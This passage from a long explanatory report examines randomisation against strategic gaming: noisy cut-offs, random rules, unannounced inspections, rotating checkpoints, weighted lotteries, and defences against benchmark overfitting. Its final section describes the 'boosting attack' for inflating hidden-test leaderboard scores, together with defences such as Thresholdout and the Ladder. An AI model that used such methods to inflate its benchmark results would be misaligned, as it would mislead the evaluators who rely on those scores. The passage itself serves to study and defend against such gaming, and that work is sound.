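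Braverman and Garg suggest that policymakers could create such noise by restricting the information decision-makers receive. The restriction has to blur the score, though. Rounding marks to the nearest ten wouldn't be enough, because someone just below a rounding boundary could raise their reported score by ten marks by faking one.

### When faking is cheaper for some groups

Richer families can pay for more test preparation, so the cost of an extra point differs between groups. Suppose applicants with true scores of at least 70 are qualified, and each can spend up to 10 on faking points. If the majority pays 1 per faked point, a cut-off of 80 admits exactly its qualified members. If an equally able minority pays 2 per point, its members can afford only five faked points, so qualified applicants with true scores between 70 and 75 stay out. If the minority instead paid 0.5 per point, its members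 could afford twenty, and unqualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 would get in.

Whether the minority finds faking easier or harder than the majority does, the decider makes more mistakes about the minority because it has fitted the cut-off to the majority. Braverman and Garg prove this for bell-curve scores when the difficulty of faking does not differ too widely between the groups. They call the minority disadvantaged in both cases, meaning only that decisions about it are less accurate, even though a minority that can fake easily gets more places than its abilities warrant.

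If the scores are noisy enough that neither group gains by faking, it no longer matters that one group can fake more easily than the other. Both groups then face the same error rate under a single cut-off. But the noise has to be large enough to deter the group that can fake more easily, and this causes extra mistakes for everyone else.

Noise can even raise overall accuracy. Braverman and Garg construct an example with two equal-sized groups in which faking costs one group ten times as much as the other. By their formulas, a cut-off on noisy scores achieves about 91% of the greatest possible improvement over guessing, compared with about 88% for the best cut-off on exact scores. They chose the numbers to prove that such cases exist, so the example doesn't show how common such cases are.

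### People who can try again

A person who gets several independent draws can largely escape the effect of chance. Suppose five universities each use the slope from 65 to 75 and hold separate draws. An applicant with a true score of 65 has no chance at any of them. Faking three points gives a 30% chance at each, and the chance of at least one place is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

The applicant has given up 3 to gain something worth 8.3, so faking is worthwhile again. Exam retakes have a similar effect. If the exam board averages four sittings, the standard deviation of the error falls from 4 to 2, so a faked point near the cut-off is worth about 2 instead of 1.

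The universities could respond by widening the range to 50 points, since five separate draws make the first points in the range up to five times as valuable. They could avoid widening it by sharing one draw, so that each applicant has a single lottery number that counts everywhere. Braverman and Garg recognise that several deciders would have to coordinate in this way, but do not analyse that case.

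The objection is strongest when faking something once improves every later attempt, as with a forged certificate or a memorised set of answers. If applicants have to fake the points again for each attempt and the random draws are independent, a second attempt is no more worthwhile than the first.

### Drawing the rule by lot

A decider can also choose at random which information to use. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) study a decider who publishes several rules and the probability of using each, then makes a new random draw for each person.

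Suppose a lender has time to check only one of two equally informative documents, a bank statement or an employment record. A loan is worth 10 to the borrower, and forging either document costs 6. If the lender always checks bank statements, an unqualified borrower gains 4 by forging one. If the lender tosses a coin to choose which document to check, forging one gives a 50% chance of a loan, worth 5, and still costs 6. Forging both costs 12 for a loan worth 10, so nobody has a reason to forge either document. A lender with time to check both documents could require both and would not need the coin.

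According to a theorem by Geary and Gouk, some random rule is more accurate than every fixed one if two conditions hold. The best fixed rule must still make mistakes, and at least two rules must tie for best, with no single response optimal against both. Geary and Gouk expect such ties where the available data overlap, because different rules can then reach equal accuracy from different facts. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

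In their proof, a fair coin decides which of the two rules applies. The proof also assumes that a rule becomes more accurate whenever people respond in a way that isn't optimal against it. This assumption fails if each forgery costs 4, because the borrower will forge both documents for 8 and defeat both rules. A fair coin then achieves nothing, but a 60:40 draw would still help. Forging the document for the less likely check would gain the borrower only 4 more, so the borrower would stop at one. The assumption can also fail when qualified people have to fake. With the cut-off at 80, the university makes more mistakes if qualified applicants don't fake optimally.

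Geary and Gouk also prove that the best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, which is true almost by definition because a decider can put all the probability on one rule. Their more useful result is a bound on the error from learning a random rule from a finite set of examples, which has the same form as the bound for fixed rules.

Everyone in this model knows the odds, so its results don't support keeping rules secret. Geary and Gouk cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who found that a decision-maker can lose considerable accuracy by making people guess the rule.

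### Rewarding a randomly chosen task

Gaming can also be real work on the wrong things, as when a teacher drills the tested topics and skips the rest. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would have to study every part of a subject if they could not know which part the examiners would test. In 2004, Bevan and Hood proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for a similar reason.

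Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employee who has two tasks and finds one of them easier. The employer wants both done but does not know which one the employee finds easier. If the employer announces the same rate of pay for both, the employee works only on the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would work if the employer could identify it. They prove that no menu of announced pay schemes in which pay rises linearly with performance will induce both kinds of employee to work on both tasks.

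Instead, the employer can announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns the full rate β, while the other earns a lower rate kβ. The employee learns the result only after doing the work. Someone who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both. If the harder task costs λ times as much effort as the easier one and r measures the employee's dislike of risk, the gap between the two efforts is

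ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

provided the employee works on both tasks at all. Take λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so that only the chosen task earns anything.

| Pay scheme | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Announced rate of 0.5 for each task | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coin toss, r = 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Coin toss, r = 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

When r is below about 0.4, the employee ignores the harder task even under the coin toss. In the admissions example, by contrast, randomness deters people who are indifferent to risk from faking.

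The employer has to pay the employee for bearing the extra risk. An announced scheme is therefore better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee hardly minds risk, or if balance matters too little to the employer. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss is better when balance matters enough and any of these holds:

- the employee's preference between the tasks is very slight
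- the employee is very averse to risk and performance is measured precisely
- the measurement errors are very small or almost the same for both tasks

In these extreme cases, the employer does almost as well as if it knew which task the employee preferred.

Ederer and colleagues compare the coin toss with simple pay schemes. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated announced contract could create the same incentives at lower cost, but they defend the coin toss by arguing that employees can understand it.

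The employer also has less need than the university to commit in advance. The university would be tempted to restore the cut-off, which would bring the faking back. An employer who chose the rates after seeing the results could save money by giving the higher rate to the task with the worse result, and an employee who expects this has even more reason to balance the two tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Ederer and colleagues found that this discretion leaves the employer at least as well off as the coin toss does.

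### What happens to honest effort

A flatter slope reduces the reward for a learned point as much as for a faked one. An applicant at 66 who refuses to cheat might need 2 units of effort to learn each point. Under a cut-off at 70, learning four points takes 8 units and wins a place worth 10. On the slope from 65 to 75, each point still takes 2 units but is worth only 1, so the applicant stops studying. Someone who can learn a point with 0.5 units keeps studying under either rule. The slope removes the incentive only for learning that takes more effort than faking.

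The loss is smaller if faking has already raised the cut-off to 80. The applicant at 66 would then need 14 more points, at a cost of 28, and would not study under that rule either. Applicants are also more likely to keep studying under a flatter slope if they value the learning itself as well as the place. Braverman and Garg do not address this objection, since they assume that altered scores never reflect real improvement.

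Uncertainty about what an exam will cover can also weaken honest effort. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when this happens by comparing exams with speed traps. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers one, and a correct answer is worth 100 to a student. If the teacher keeps the topic secret, learning any one topic is worth 10 on average. A student for whom the effort of learning a topic is equivalent to a loss of 6 will learn all ten, and a student for whom it is equivalent to a loss of 15 will learn none. If the teacher announces the topic, both students will learn only that topic.

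Lazear therefore concludes that the teacher should announce exactly what the test requires when students find learning hard, and keep it secret when they learn easily. In a class with both kinds of student, either choice sacrifices some learning. The same reasoning suggests that a police force with few patrols should publish their locations if hiding them would leave the chance of a fine too low to deter anyone. Lazear assumes that the examiner can test only part of the syllabus, whereas Ederer and colleagues show that uncertainty can help even when the employer measures every task.

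Police can also concentrate their checks in time. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that occasional bursts of intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. Suppose a fine is 100 and a driver gains 20 by speeding. Checking 10% of drivers every day makes the expected fine 10, which deters nobody. With the same resources, the police could check 25% of drivers on two days in five. The expected fine on those days would be 25, which is enough to deter speeding. The police may choose the days at random, but deterrence depends on drivers knowing which days they are.

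### Equal candidates, unequal results

If the chance of admission rises with the score between 65 and 75, two applicants who both score 70 have equal chances, but half the time one gets in and the other does not. A fixed cut-off gives them the same result.

But a fixed cut-off guarantees equal treatment only for equal scores, not for equal ability. If the exam's error has a standard deviation of 4, two applicants with ability exactly at the cut-off also get different results half the time. The slope makes the role of chance visible and, if the university adds it to an already noisy exam, increases it. The objection to randomness therefore carries more weight when the score is precise. An applicant with an accurately measured 72 deserves a place but loses it 30% of the time. People who judge fairness by results will object to that, but those who judge it by the chances applicants had beforehand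 may accept it in return for less faking.

Braverman and Garg point out that some jurisdictions require college admissions to follow a fixed rule, and that a law may entitle applicants with identical features to identical outcomes. Such requirements rule out an open lottery but formally allow a fixed cut-off on noisy scores, because everyone with the same recorded score gets the same outcome. A court might still object to an exam deliberately made less exact.

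A duty to explain decisions is easier to reconcile with chance. A university can publish its slope and tell a rejected applicant that a score of 68 gave them a 30% chance of admission and that they lost the draw. Whether this counts as an explanation depends on how the law defines one. An employer that tosses a coin to choose which task to reward can publish the odds in advance but can fully explain a bonus only after the work is done. Geary and Gouk accept that existing regulation may limit the use of random rules and suggest that regulators may need to reconsider it. NatWest Group, a British bank, funded their work, and lending is one of the uses they have in mind.

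## What happened when institutions made checks and choices random?

Public bodies used chance to control their own staff long before anyone compared it with noise in machine learning. In *Control Over Bureaucracy* (2009, first printed in 1995), Christopher Hood calls this "contrived randomness" and counts it among four basic ways to control public officials, along with competition, mutuality (colleagues keeping watch on one another) and review by an overseer. A tax authority uses contrived randomness when it moves inspectors between districts without warning, and a prison inspectorate uses it when it arrives unannounced. An inspector who doesn't know which firms he will handle next year has little chance to build a corrupt arrangement with any of them.

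Hood later helped to apply the idea to hospitals, where published targets had produced a large amount of gaming.

### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the Department of Health gave public health care organisations in England an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organisations that scored badly faced public shaming and sometimes dismissal. Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 5.3% did. By March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting over a year for a planned hospital admission. The figures for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%.

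Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare these figures with evidence from inspections and surveys. For 2004/05, official data showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one systematically audited the data hospitals supplied about themselves.

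Bevan and Hood blame part of the problem on publishing every detail of the measurement in advance. They would keep the process open and publish everything afterwards, but leave some uncertainty at the time. Drivers may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are switched on or exactly what speed triggers them. A lottery can likewise publish all its rules without revealing the winning numbers. They also want random visits to hospitals and a proper audit of the data.

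Less predictable measurement would stop only some of the gaming they describe.

| What managers did | Would unpredictable timing stop it? |
|---|---|
| Cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when performance counted | Yes, if they could not tell which period would count |
| Recorded ambulance responses of eight to nine minutes as under eight | No, but an audit of the records could |
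| Kept patients in ambulances outside until the hospital could see them within four hours | Partly, if an inspector might arrive and see the queue |
| Delayed follow-up eye appointments | No, because nobody measured them |

The case for hiding a threshold is clearest when the person being monitored would try to stay under it. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and he seems to have been able to stop when he had good reason to think he was suspected. A statistical method applied to his past records would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold at the time, he would probably have kept his patients' deaths below it.

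Surprise is also hard to preserve. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where staff nearly always gave the inspection team a useful tip-off during a visit. Such tips help inspectors, but someone in the inspectorate can also warn the home. Bevan and Hood claim only that their proposals could plausibly reduce gaming. They show that hospitals gamed predictable targets, but they had no case of a health service that tried random ones.

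### What secrecy and randomness cost

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues more generally for three related methods. A designer can keep the metric secret, choose it after people have acted, or publish it but set its weights at random. For example, a university might judge lecturers on teaching, publications and administration, and draw the weights at random at the end of the year. A lecturer who has found an easy way to inflate their publication count then can't be sure that publications will carry much weight.

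Keeping a metric secret works only if people understand the underlying goal, since students who don't know the subject of a test have no reason to study for it. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people infer the metric from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when the designer uses them once and then replaces them, as examiners do with new questions each year. Managers who are judged on the results also have a reason to leak the metric.

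Choosing the metric afterwards gives the chooser room for favouritism. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to the weights, or to dropping parts of an index that everyone knew about beforehand. The chooser can also commit in advance to a random procedure, which removes that discretion. But random weights will not match what the designer cares about. If teaching matters most and the draw gives it a weight of 10%, a good teacher loses out. Manheim expects participants to see this as unfair and to lose some motivation.

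Manheim did not test any of these arguments about design. Field studies offer some evidence, though many vary the number of checks instead of their predictability.

### More checks or less predictable checks

Suppose an inspector visits a care home 12 times a year. Running the home properly costs the owner 2 a day, and the fine for being caught not doing so is 100. If the owner knows the dates, the home runs properly only on those 12 days. If the inspector makes the same 12 visits on random dates, the chance of a visit on any given day is about 3.3%, so the expected fine for not running the home properly is about 3.3 a day. This is more than the 2 a day the owner would save, so the owner does best to run the home properly every day.

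If running the home properly costs 5 a day instead, random visits achieve nothing, but visits on known dates would secure 12 good days, as with Lazear's police force that has too few patrols. Random visits would have an effect only if the inspector made at least 19 a year. A study that makes inspections both more frequent and less predictable therefore cannot show which change mattered.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), one of the best-known experiments on audits, tested the effect of auditing more often. It covered road projects in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects, but Olken had a randomly chosen group of villages told in advance that they were certain to be audited. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they had cost, and Olken compared the estimates with what the villages claimed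 to have spent. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending, the gap between the two figures, by about 8 percentage points.

The experiment assigned villages to groups at random, but the treated villages were certain to be audited. The other villages had a 4% chance of an audit, and they lost more money. So the experiment shows that a certain check can work much better than a very unlikely one. Officials in the audited villages did evade the audits somewhat, by giving more of the project jobs to their relatives.

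Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Past audits reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action about 20% more likely. The lottery made the comparison fair and stopped politicians from targeting their opponents for audits. But both groups faced the lottery, so the 8% is the effect of having been audited rather than of random selection. Researchers would have to compare the lottery with a published timetable to learn whether unpredictable audits deter corruption more than scheduled ones.

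*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that included unannounced decoy visits to police stations, in which people posing as victims tried to report a crime. It reports that, of the measures tested, only the decoy visits and training had robust effects. An officer who might be facing a decoy has a reason to treat every complainant properly. Again, though, the decoys increased the number of checks as well as making them unpredictable.

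### The drink-driving trial

A later trial in Rajasthan separated the two. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) worked with the police on a campaign covering 40 stations in 2010 and another 183 in 2011. According to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary from a crime-policy centre at George Mason University, 147 stations had checkpoints and 76 did not.

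Before the trial, each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. One group of stations always set up checkpoints at the best place, on the best day of the week. The other group moved between the three places on random days. All checks ran from 7 to 10 in the evening. In a separate draw, the researchers assigned each station one, two or three checks a week, so rotating stations did no more checking on average than fixed ones. With two checks a week, a fixed station checked one road twice a week, and a rotating station checked each of its three roads about twice every three weeks.

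Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The number of drunk drivers caught per night stayed steady at rotating checkpoints but fell at fixed ones.

The decline in drunk drivers caught at fixed checkpoints is close to a direct observation of gaming. Accidents across the station's whole area did not fall significantly, which suggests that many drivers had changed their route. Data from the checked road alone would have made the campaign look successful.

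Several features of the trial limit what it shows about predictability:

- **Coverage.** Rotation spread the checks over three roads as well as making them harder to predict. A published timetable for the same three roads would have separated these effects, but the trial did not include one.
- **Attribution.** In the abstract, Banerjee and colleagues credit the falls of 17% and 25% to rotating checkpoints. In the introduction, they give about the same figures for all stations with checkpoints and add that the effect came mainly from those that rotated.
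- **Period.** The trial's registry entry, Banerjee (2017), *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, measures the falls over a two-month crackdown and the next six weeks. The 2024 draft extends the second period to three months.
- **Rare events.** A typical station without checkpoints had about 0.03 night-time accidents a day, so a fall of 17% means one fewer accident roughly every 200 days. Police records also do not show which accidents involved drink.

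Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other also does not prove that the groups differ. The case for a real difference is stronger here because the catches moved as the theory predicts.

How common checkpoints were beforehand also matters. On 925 nights at stations without the campaign, observers saw only seven checkpoints. The checks were therefore new to drivers in Rajasthan, while drivers in a place with regular checks would already have habits and expectations about them.

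Banerjee and colleagues used a model of how drivers learn to examine the role of expectations. The model treats a driver like a gambler who can find out how well each of several slot machines pays only by playing it. Each time drivers take a road, they learn something about the police there. The researchers fitted the model to the data and found that drivers began with almost no firm beliefs about checks on their favourite road, so they learned very quickly.

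The best strategy in the model depends on what drivers believe at first. With the beliefs drivers held in Rajasthan, the best campaign lasts 100 days, because the police have to convince them that checks can happen on every road. If drivers already understood the police's strategy correctly, the best campaign would last only 20 days and put 90% of the checkpoints on the favourite road, to make it obvious that a crackdown had started. This result agrees with the theory of crackdowns by Eeckhout and colleagues, in which concentrated and visible checks can deter more than scattered ones.

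### Vendors who learn to hide

A trial in Chile comes closer to isolating the effect of a predictable schedule. In *Slippery Fish*, González-Lira and Mobarak studied vendors who sold hake during the month-long ban on fishing for it each September. They varied how often inspectors visited and whether the visits followed a predictable schedule, then sent mystery shoppers to check whether vendors were still selling the fish. Predictable visits were less effective than unpredictable ones.

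Frequent visits were less effective as well. Besides posing a threat, each visit teaches the vendor something about how inspectors work. Banerjee and colleagues cite the same research as showing that vendors learned to disguise illegal sales, especially under intense enforcement. This evidence is unusually good because the mystery shoppers measured the illegal sales themselves, including those the inspectors missed. A regulator who counted only the violations inspectors found would have wrongly concluded that vendors were complying more, when they were hiding their sales better.

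### Unannounced hospital inspections

Hospital inspections produced less encouraging results. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied unannounced visits by the main accreditation body for American hospitals. Among older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, 7.03% of those admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The difference is about one death per 550 admissions.

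The result may mean that inspections save lives, but it also counts against the idea that surprise keeps hospitals permanently alert. If the possibility of a visit were enough, care would be equally good whether or not inspectors were in the building. The improvement seems to have lasted only while staff knew that someone was watching. An American hospital can expect one of these visits only about every three years, so the chance of an inspection on most days is tiny. The study did not measure gaming, and because the researchers could not assign the inspection dates, something else about those weeks might explain so small a difference.

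Ehlers and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of advance warning in a randomised trial of 23 Danish public hospitals. Twelve received unannounced inspections and eleven received announced ones, and the inspectors judged them against the same 113 indicators. The failure rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in the unannounced inspections, a difference that was not statistically significant. It should have been higher if hospitals clean up before announced visits.

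Because the two groups had the same number of inspections, this is a purer test of predictability than the drink-driving trial, but its outcome is narrower. Some accreditation standards concern written procedures and the organisation of care, which managers can't change much in the few weeks before a visit. A surprise inspection is more likely to expose something that staff can change overnight, such as the number of nurses on a ward. The trial also measured what inspectors found, not how hospitals behaved during the rest of the year.

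The results for the Danish hospitals and the drivers in Rajasthan probably differed because the drivers could respond more easily. A driver who knows where the checkpoint is can take another road that evening with little effort. Unpredictability helps more when evasion is that quick and easy.

### An admissions lottery weighted by rank

Institutions can also apply chance to the decision itself. Sohl-Dickstein's proposal for competitive schools and jobs is to rank the candidates as usual and then draw lots, with each candidate's chance proportional to

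1 / (k + rank),

where k is roughly the number of top-tier candidates. With k = 100, the candidate ranked first has about twice the chance of the one ranked 100th and eleven times the chance of the one ranked 1,000th.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, and the college scales the chances so that they add up to 100.

| Rank | Chance if the top 100 get in | Chance in the weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
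| 1 | 100% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 16.45% |
| 101 | 0% | 16.37% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.6% |

Before the lottery, moving from 101st to 100th place turned a certain rejection into a certain offer. In the lottery, the same move raises a candidate's chance by about 0.5% of its previous value, or 0.08 percentage points, so there is little reason to spend a month polishing the application to gain one place. Even a trick that lifts a candidate from 200th to 100th adds only 5.5 percentage points.

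The lottery also gives a small incentive to people who previously had none. A candidate in the top 100 used to gain nothing by climbing from 11th to 1st, but now the same climb raises their chance of selection by almost 3 percentage points. Sohl-Dickstein's rule removes the intense pressure near the cut-off and spreads a much weaker pressure over everyone, with most of it near the top.

If the ranking is any good, random selection would exclude many of the best candidates. The top 100 would receive only about 23 of the 100 places. The bottom thousand would receive about 21, because there are so many of them, even though each has a poor chance.

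That number may also grow. Under the old rule, someone who expected to come 1,500th had no reason to apply, but under the lottery they have a chance and applying takes little effort. If another 2,000 weak candidates enter, the top 100 would get 19 places instead of 23. A college could prevent this by admitting only the best few hundred to the draw, but candidates just below that new cut-off would then have a reason to game the ranking.

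Sohl-Dickstein expects other benefits, including a more diverse intake and the occasional unlikely candidate who turns out to be exceptional. These benefits depend on how much the ranking misses about applicants. If it measures little beyond the quality of their coaching, giving 77 places to people outside the top 100 does little harm and may do some good.

The nearest precedent is the lottery that the Netherlands used for decades to allocate places at medical school. Better school grades brought better odds, and applicants with the very highest grades were later admitted without a draw. *The Returns to Medical School* (Ketel et al., 2016) estimates how much a medical career adds to earnings by comparing applicants who won the lottery with applicants who lost. That comparison does not show whether the lottery made pupils less inclined to chase marks, which would require comparing pupils who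 faced the lottery with similar pupils who faced a cut-off.

### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders have tried a more cautious approach, the partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. Supporters usually argue that reviewers can recognise very good and very bad proposals but disagree about those in between, so a fine ranking of these is largely chance.

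A second argument for funding lotteries is that they save scientists' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modelled funding as a contest in which scientists spend time improving their proposals. When money is scarce, the time they lose can be worth about as much as the science that the grants pay for. Drawing lots among proposals that are good enough makes the last improvements less valuable, so scientists in the model spend less time on them.

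How much a lottery reduces the incentive to game a ranking depends on its design. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants. Under a strict ranking, moving from 21st to 20th place raises the chance of a grant from 0 to 100%. Now suppose the funder gives grants to the top 10 and draws lots for the other 10 among the next 30 candidates. Moving from 41st to 40th place then raises the chance by 33 percentage points, and moving from 11th to 10th raises it by 67. The largest gain from moving up one place is a third smaller, but there are now two thresholds where gaming can help instead of one. If the funder drew lots for all 20 grants among the top 40, each of them would have a 50% chance, and there would again be only one threshold.

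Survey responses give little evidence that a lottery makes grant applicants work less on their proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. Liu and colleagues (2020) invited 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019 to take a survey, and 126 replied. Most respondents said that the lottery had not changed the time they spent on their application. That makes sense, since they still had to persuade reviewers that their proposal was good enough to enter the draw. The survey relied on memory and left out people who disliked the scheme too much to apply.

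The same survey found that 63% of respondents accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% accepted a lottery and 37% opposed it. Past winners were more favourable to lotteries than losers were, which is a reason to be careful with surveys taken after the draw.

The evidence on diversity is more promising, but the study design is weaker. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial lotteries for its small grants in 2022. It has reported more applications from, and awards to, researchers from ethnic minorities, and winners from a wider range of universities. Lotteries could produce this by removing any bias in how reviewers rank the middle group, and the prospect of a fair chance may also attract people who would not otherwise have applied. But comparing the years before and after the change can't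 separate either effect from other changes in who applies.

It is harder to tell whether lotteries fund better or worse research. Chance alone decides which proposals in a draw win, so later differences between winners and losers measure how a grant affects a researcher's work, not whether reviewers would have picked better projects. To test that, a funder would have to ask reviewers to rank the middle group, draw lots without using the ranking, and check years later whether the highly ranked winners had done better than the other winners.

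None of this work measured gaming itself. Survey respondents reported hours, which don't distinguish time spent making an experiment sounder from time spent making it sound more exciting. A direct test would assign some calls for proposals to a lottery and others to a ranking, then have independent experts compare what applicants promised with what they could realistically deliver.

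## Can noisy feedback protect a benchmark from being overfitted?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which developers compare their models. The organiser usually keeps the correct answers secret but lets developers submit many times and publishes their scores on a leaderboard. Developers learn something about the hidden test from every score. Adaptive overfitting occurs when they use earlier scores to choose later submissions and end up fitting chance features of that particular test. Adding noise to the feedback is meant to hide information about the test items, unlike adding noise to training rewards, which leaves a flawed target in place.

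### How scores leak the answers

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no items and someone guesses at random. Their expected score is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25/10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. If 1,000 people guess at random, the best of them will score about 3.2 standard errors above average, or 51.6%.

One person can get much further by combining guesses. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a "boosting attack" in which a participant submits many random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each item by a majority vote among them. The kept guesses are each right on about 50.4% of items, but a majority vote among 500 of them is right on about 57%. The participant can also reverse the answers of the guesses that scored below 50% and let all 1,000 vote.

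| Final submission after 1,000 random guesses | Leaderboard score | Score on new items |
|---|---|---|
| The best single guess | 51.6% | 50% |
| Majority vote of guesses above 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Majority vote of all guesses, with the worse half reversed | 60% | 50% |

More submissions raise the majority vote's score far more than they raise the best single guess's score. With 4,000 guesses, the best one would score about 51.8%, but the majority vote of the better half would score about 64%. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's score inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden items.

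The organiser can add random noise to every score. If the noise is as large as the standard error, a vote among the better-scoring half of the submissions still reaches 55% accuracy. Noise ten times as large would limit it to 50.7%, but would also prevent an honest developer from detecting a two-point improvement. Both of the best-known defences therefore limit how often the organiser reveals new information.

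### Thresholdout, step by step

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. It stands between the developer and the hidden data and answers questions such as "how accurate is this model?" The organiser sets a tolerance, for example 4 points, and a budget B. For each question, the algorithm then does the following:

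1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. It adds random noise to the tolerance and checks whether the gap between the two accuracies is larger.
3. If the gap is within the noisy tolerance, it returns the training accuracy.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden accuracy plus fresh noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

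If a model scores 80% on the training data and 78% on the hidden data, the algorithm will usually return the 80% the developer already knew, so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If another model scores 90% on the training data and 79% on the hidden data, the algorithm might return 79.6%, which reveals more but uses up part of the budget.

Without noise in the tolerance, a developer could alter a model slightly until the type of reply changed, and so work out its hidden score precisely. Dwork and colleagues set the noise to satisfy differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. Under this standard, replacing any single hidden item must barely change the probability of any series of replies. A model that a developer builds from those replies then cannot depend much on particular hidden items, so it should do about as well on new ones.

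Their main theorem is that, with high probability, every answer is close to the model's true accuracy until the budget runs out. Developers can ask a number of questions that is exponential in the size of the hidden set, provided that the number of questions on which they have overfitted the training data grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The theorem's constants are very large, however. With a budget of 10, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points with 95% probability would take about 70 million hidden items by the paper's formula. A million questions would take about 112 million. The theorem shows that the number of items needed grows slowly with the number of questions, but it does not give a practical size for a test set.

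In practice, much less data may be enough than the theorem requires. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 hidden examples and 10,000 candidate variables, all random. The analyst built a classifier from 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets. Its ordinary score on the hidden examples was over 63%, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting and gave an estimate that was accurate to within its tolerance of 4 points. When 20 of the variables did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used less noise and a lower tolerance than the theorem requires.

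The budget is the main practical weakness. Large neural networks can score close to 100% on their training data, so the gap would exceed the tolerance on almost every question, and each time this would use up some of the budget. Under the theorem, an organiser can replace the training score with another estimate, such as a score on a public practice test. But on a shared leaderboard, one careless or hostile team could still exhaust the budget for everyone.

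### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, adds no noise. If a submission beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old best score.

If the margin is one point and the best score is 80%, someone whose submission scores 80.6% learns only that it was not good enough. A submission that scores 81.7% is reported as 82%, and the next has to exceed 83%.

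This leaves the boosting attack with little to combine. If the first random guess on the 10,000-item test is reported as 50%, about one later guess in 44 will exceed 51%. After one does and is reported as 51%, only about one in 30,000 will exceed 52%, so a thousand guesses would usually produce just one new score.

The proof works by counting the possible series of replies. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a simple example with a version of the Ladder that reports only whether a submission beat the previous best. Over 50 submissions, about 14 million possible histories end with a seventh improvement, so at most that many different models could result. The margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 5,000 hidden items, the guaranteed margin is 4.7 points for the seventh improvement, compared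 with 2.4 points for the first.

A wider margin reveals less about the test but hides small, real improvements. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between two submissions. Under an attack designed for it, this version's scores showed only a small bias, while those of an ordinary leaderboard were strongly inflated. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the rankings barely changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder did little harm there.

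The usual design runs a separate Ladder for each team, so a participant can exploit it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest avoiding this problem by running one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) introduces an algorithm that does add noise, and presents an attack that this algorithm resists better than earlier leaderboard algorithms do.

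### Leaderboards with many scores

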